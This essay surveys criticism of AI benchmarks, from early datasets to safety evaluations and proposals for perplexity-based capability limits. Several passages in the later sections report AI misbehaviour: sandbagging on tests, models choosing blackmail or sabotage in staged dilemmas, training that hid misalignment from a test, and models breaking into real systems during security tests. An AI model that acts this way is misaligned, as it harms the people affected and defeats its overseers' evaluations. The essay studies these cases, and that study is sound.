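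Benchmarking is also older than DARPA's contests. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, begin their history around 1960 at Bell Labs, where Highleyman and Kamentsky asked 50 people to write the alphabet and the ten digits, then stored the 1,800 characters on punched cards. Other laboratories asked for copies. One method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, scored 19.6% on the shared data. Highleyman called the dataset an "unintended, incomplete" standard. These researchers adopted a common test to check each other's claims, without a funder forcing them to. This weakens Koch and Peterson's link between benchmarking and the loss of scientific autonomy, although DARPA's contests did give an outside body power over the field's goals.

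Orr and Kang's last case, the Netflix Prize, is evidence both for and against the thesis. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. Netflix never used the winning entry, because the gain did not justify the engineering work. As Koch and Peterson would expect, the contest rewarded accuracy and ignored how much work an entry would take to use. But the winning entry combined 104 algorithms, the opposite of a monoculture. Benchmarks seem to favour a single approach only when one is far ahead of the rest.

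Interviews by another team give the thesis some independent support. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing. The researchers described recurring cycles in the field but saw no historical parallel for recent changes in its benchmark culture or its shared software. Koch and Peterson hardly discuss shared software.

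*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's paper, makes central an argument that was only partly present in the 2024 version, that benchmarking and deep learning formed a "symbiosis". Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled. The networks were so opaque that peers found it difficult to judge them in any other way, so the field relied on benchmarks even more. This better explains why the two grew together, but it makes benchmarking partly a result of deep learning's success and therefore harder to single out as the cause. Neither version appears to have been published in a journal.

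### What the monoculture achieved

Koch and Peterson are less hostile to benchmarks than the critics of 2020 and 2021. They agree with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks drove progress, and they credit the monoculture with bringing the field closer to its original goal of general AI. That progress challenges the belief, common since the Second World War, that science advances best when researchers set their own agenda. They weigh it against the drawbacks of large models, including electricity use, invasions of privacy and social biases that are hard to trace. They say it is impossible to determine whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than basic science does.

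Some of their interviewees expected the gains from scaling to run out. François Chollet, a software developer and prominent critic of current methods, said the field had been "in diminishing returns territory for years". He roughly estimated that training runs costing a hundred times as much had produced models perhaps twice as good. He thought researchers would eventually have to explore new directions.

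Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had predicted too little progress. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to reach only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. AI's successes on open problems outside test sets also suggest that it progressed faster over these two years than most people expected.

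Chollet's ratio may still be right, because spending has also risen and Todd's comparison does not measure progress per dollar. But diminishing returns can still be very large, and the dominant approach had not stalled. Some gains came from changes other than size. Koch and Peterson noted in 2024 that the expense of scaling had already led to real innovations in how researchers design, train and run models.

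### Ideas whose value shows late

Lotfi and colleagues argue that a successful field may still be neglecting ideas it will need later. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it refers to a trait that evolved for one purpose and became decisive for another. Bones in the jaws of early mammals, for example, later became part of the ear. Ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if someone preserves them until they are needed, and they argue that benchmarks make this harder.

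Koch and Peterson use neural networks as one of their examples. In the late 1990s, support vector machines scored better on the benchmarks of the time and most researchers moved to them. A small group kept working on neural networks despite the scores, which is partly why the current monoculture exists. A 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference, but it was accepted and became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

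All these ideas survived, so they show at most that benchmarks can delay a good idea. Even the delay may have been reasonable, since neural translation systems existed by 1997 but won on benchmarks only once computers, data and training methods had improved. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. They compare their position to species conservation, which people support without knowing which species will prove useful.

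Koch and Peterson mainly propose that conferences rank papers by several standards in parallel, such as novelty and benchmark performance, and accept the best from each list. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, would instead judge a paper by whether its experiments detect a pattern that its central idea predicts. Small laboratories can often run such experiments, so this standard would reduce the advantage of companies with more computing power. Both proposals are easy to try, and a conference could test the first by tracking the accepted papers for ten years.

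### Popular votes as an alternative

Koch and Peterson thought in 2024 that a new kind of ranking might bring back some of the breadth of organic evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter any prompt, compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. A formula borrowed from chess turns the votes into a ranking. Voters can weigh accuracy, clarity, style and anything else they care about. Koch and Peterson added that nobody knows which of these values the voters apply, or how competent they are to judge.

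In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that a few companies had privately tested several versions of a model on the ranking site and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. This practice can raise a model's rating by luck alone. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be almost 19 points too high.

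This shows that broader criteria are not enough to stop companies from gaming a ranking that is valuable to them, though the voters' judgements still have some worth and the site could require companies to publish every result. Companies have even more freedom with the tests in their own announcements. Baack and colleagues conclude that these serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for marketing. Such a system is not organic, because peers do not make the judgement, and it is only loosely formal, because companies choose different tests.

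### The spread to other sciences

Koch and Peterson also predicted that the monoculture would spread to other sciences. Scientists who adopt deep learning need data and computers on a scale that only large companies can supply, and they can judge an opaque model only by its score. Koch and Peterson's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had long held a prediction contest with clear measures of success, and AlphaFold effectively solved the task without explaining how proteins fold.

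The largest study of AI's effect on science did find a narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. According to Physics World, the papers spanned six disciplines and the years 1980 to 2025. Hao and colleagues report that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. Yet according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, the range of topics shrank by 4.63% and engagement between scientists fell by 22%.

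AI may not have caused the gap in output, because more productive scientists may also adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing of topics is modest, and Hao and colleagues attribute it to a move towards areas with plenty of data. This finding broadly fits Koch and Peterson's prediction but provides little evidence about benchmarks.

AlphaFold seems to have broadened research. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Biologists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate. A tool that fills gaps in the data can evidently draw researchers towards neglected subjects, at least in basic research. Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug development.

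In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) used a simulation to suggest when each outcome is likely. They modelled 100 research teams, each facing 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to tackle a problem. The value of each decision depended on several of the others. In each round, a team could copy a more successful neighbour, try a change of its own or ask an AI tool, which could advise on ten of the decisions. One version of the tool advised every team to copy the current leader's choices on those ten.

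Uniform advice reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average. It still improved final results when the ten decisions were nearly independent of the other ten and teams used the tool in moderation. When the two halves were closely connected, the advice helped little at best and heavy use made results worse, because choices that worked for the leader did not suit teams that had made the other decisions differently. Teams with broad expertise often gained early but ended up worse off because they settled too soon on a mediocre solution.

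Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped under a much wider range of conditions, and with light use it preserved or slightly increased variety. This tool was idealised because it could calculate exactly which single change would help a team most, but a version that sometimes made mistakes did only slightly worse. A third version of the tool passed on the choices of a team picked at random from the top tenth, and on closely connected problems it ranged from useless to harmful. Advice in this model therefore did harm when it ignored a team's other decisions, as well as when it was the same for everyone.

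Benchmarks could make the advice more uniform if developers train their AI research assistants to do well on the same tests. Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, therefore recommend benchmarks on which a model's performance is hard to predict from existing scores. Performance on current benchmarks is much easier to predict, since an average of eleven benchmarks predicted the scores on others well.

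## What the critique means for AI evaluation and safety tests, 2024 to 2026

The critics of 2020 and 2021 wrote mostly about how benchmarks affected research. Since then, companies and governments have begun to use test results in safety decisions. OpenAI uses them to apply its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, and acknowledges in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that faulty tests can distort the safety arguments behind a release. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose "systemic risks" under the European Union's AI Act.

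A wrong test result can now do harm in either direction. If a test understates a model's dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, the company may release the model with too few safeguards. If a test overstates how well a model behaves, people may trust the model with work it should not have.

### The critique in evaluation research

Criticism of benchmarks has become a field of its own. Eriksson's team, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that dealt mainly with the faults of benchmarks. Almost 55% of them dated from 2023 or later. Besides older complaints about labels and documentation, the publications covered contamination (test questions or answers in a model's training data) and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The team found the publications by following citations to and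 from well-cited critical papers. This is a good way to identify objections, but it cannot show how many researchers share them.

In a second review, *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the benchmarks themselves. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those that mentioned language models and benchmarks. A language model discarded the irrelevant ones, then 29 experts read the rest and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded how well each paper showed that its test measured what it was meant to measure (the test's construct validity).

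| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Selects at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The problem in the second-to-last row is the easiest to fix and perhaps the most surprising. A model that answers 80% of 200 questions correctly has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Many small leads on leaderboards could therefore be luck.

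Bean and colleagues also give an example of how a test's origin can limit it. AIME, the school mathematics competition that companies cited most often in their 2025 announcements, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, made up 8.1% of the sample. They have a more basic problem, because many measure concepts such as "harmlessness" that have no agreed definition.

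The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also ends in 2024 and excludes the private tests that companies run before a release. Still, nearly half of the benchmarks came with no evidence of validity three years after Raji and colleagues made validity central to their critique.

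### How a coding test wore out

SWE-bench Verified was a careful attempt to build a realistic test. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source software projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix, which must pass tests the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had experts check 1,699 problems and kept 500. Companies then used the benchmark widely in their announcements, and OpenAI used progress on these kinds of tasks to inform its Preparedness Framework.

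In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug and still fail.

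The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best model already had 80.9%, so almost no room was left to measure further progress. The same thing had happened to MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which puts the highest fair score at about 93%.

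Contamination was the other problem. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, the model recalled a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini could do so from only a problem's identification number.

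OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public version had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that top score came from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution can pass.

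Contamination and lenient tests make a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look less capable. These errors partly cancel out in the score, which makes them harder to notice. Underestimating a model is the more worrying error for a company checking whether it has reached a dangerous level of skill.

### Safety scores that measure something else

Safety tests can also go wrong by measuring general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose with their scores on capability tests. Eriksson and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt current safety tests. For example, if an honesty test asks whether common misconceptions are true, a model that knows more will score higher without being any more honest. Its developer can then present the gain in knowledge as progress on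 safety.

Psychologists have had a way to describe this problem since 1955. As Kearns explains, a good measure needs convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with other tests of the same trait, and discriminant validity, meaning that it can be told apart from tests of other traits. Safety benchmarks that closely follow general ability lack discriminant validity. Improvement on them may still be real, because greater ability may prevent some failures, such as wrong medical advice. But a company learns nothing more about whether to release a model from a safety score that could be predicted from capability alone.

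Some safety scores behave differently. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic greatly changed one model's safety score with small amounts of extra training. Their test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. The team generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that refused the unethical option, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of this data to about 1%.

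The low rate was misleading because training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits of other kinds of situation. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it hides misalignment from the test without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had gone through this training, almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

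Critics had feared this kind of overfitting on ImageNet, but Recht and colleagues did not find it there. The results probably differed because researchers working on ImageNet mostly looked for better general methods, which also worked on new pictures, while Anthropic's team had made training examples to resemble the test.

The team got a better result by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This training set was about 28 times smaller than the largest set of imitation dilemmas and much less like the test, yet it reduced the rate just as far, and the model did better on the audits. A safety score is therefore more trustworthy when the training did not resemble the test, but outsiders rarely know whether it did because companies publish few details of their training data. Audits have limits too, and Anthropic describes evaluations such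 as Petri, its automated auditing tool, as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

A test's environment can also mislead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. A metric that counted only successful break-ins would have recorded this behaviour as a good result. The incidents also complicate efforts to predict real conduct from simulated tests, since a model may act differently when it believes it is in a simulation.

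### One number as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI developers agree on limits to their models' abilities and suggested using a single measure, perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with *People must remain in control of the future*, which describes the general aim of limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

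Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

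Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that other methods mainly harness it. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he expects "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects models to become more aware of being tested. That is an argument for using perplexity, which should depend much less on whether a model recognises the test than the results of a staged dilemma do.

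The proposal avoids some of the faults that Raji and colleagues found in benchmarks. It doesn't require an arbitrary list of tasks, and developers can use text a model has never seen. Publishing the figures has already been useful. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the first rate, OpenAI would need nine or ten years to get from o3's level, about 0.90, to Pachocki's range; at the second, it would need less than a year and a half.

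Four days after Altman and Brockman's post, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also objected to using loss as the basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

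| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Perplexity also did not reflect an important change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's measure of ability sped up later that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

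Ivanov estimated this gap from 19 publicly available models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the pattern also holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because a cap would give companies a reason to work harder on whatever it does not cover.

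Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable. Companies could also shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Koch and Peterson described a field that moved towards whatever its benchmarks rewarded, and a cap on one number could similarly push companies towards whatever that number doesn't measure.

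Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, though this problem is more manageable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity per token. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of one in sixteen. If the word is one token, the perplexity per token is 16. If it is two tokens with a probability of one in four each, the perplexity per token is 4, although the prediction is equally good. Ivanov corrected for this and found that the result changed little whether the text was code, web pages or something else. Developers could do the same if they agreed on a common set of texts.

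Kaplan would add three measures to loss: a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures. These additions address the objections better than any refinement of perplexity could, but they bring back the problems of ordinary benchmarks, including contamination and arbitrary choices of task.

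Perplexity is most defensible as one warning sign among several. Kaplan says that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A very low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model closely, but a high loss is not enough to declare it safe. OpenAI has not settled the harder political questions. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

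### Alternatives in use

Evaluators now use several of the methods that Raji and colleagues recommended in place of general benchmarks. Anthropic's staged dilemmas are adversarial tests, since their designers look for situations in which a model will fail. Kutasov and colleagues also used ablation, removing one step at a time from the process that produced their training data. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%. OpenAI's reviews of the coding tests applied error analysis to the benchmark as well as the model. Raji and colleagues used "audit" to mean a comparison of results across groups of people, but Anthropic uses it to mean a search for bad behaviour across many situations.

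Only some of this work builds on the 2021 papers. Eriksson and colleagues and Bean and colleagues both base their definition of a benchmark on that of Raji and colleagues. OpenAI's two reviews mention none of the 2021 papers. The company began to suspect its tests when progress slowed and a model solved problems it should not have been able to solve. Kutasov's research followed an earlier Anthropic study of blackmail by AI models, and the dispute over perplexity grew out of a debate about how to slow AI development. The critique shaped academic reviews of evaluation, while the companies seem to have found many of the same faults through their own failures. Their findings make the critique more convincing because the companies had an incentive to want good scores.

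Better-designed tests can still be informative. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Unlike a benchmark percentage, it is measured in units of time, which people outside the field can understand, and METR can extend it by adding longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that the horizon, about an hour in March 2025, has reached up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks. It now doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely in software, and the longer ones often require more expertise as well as more time, so the figure does not measure how long a model can work on tasks in general.

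Measuring how long a task takes requires someone to do it, which is expensive when the task occupies an expert for a month. Much long work also has no answer that a program can check. For such work, researchers have turned to open-world evaluations, in which an AI system attempts a long task in a real setting and people examine what it did. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction with GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole. This approach is closer to the organic evaluation that Koch and Peterson describe, in which peers weigh several qualities at once. It is also slow and costly, and a few detailed cases can show that a system is capable of something without showing how often it would succeed.
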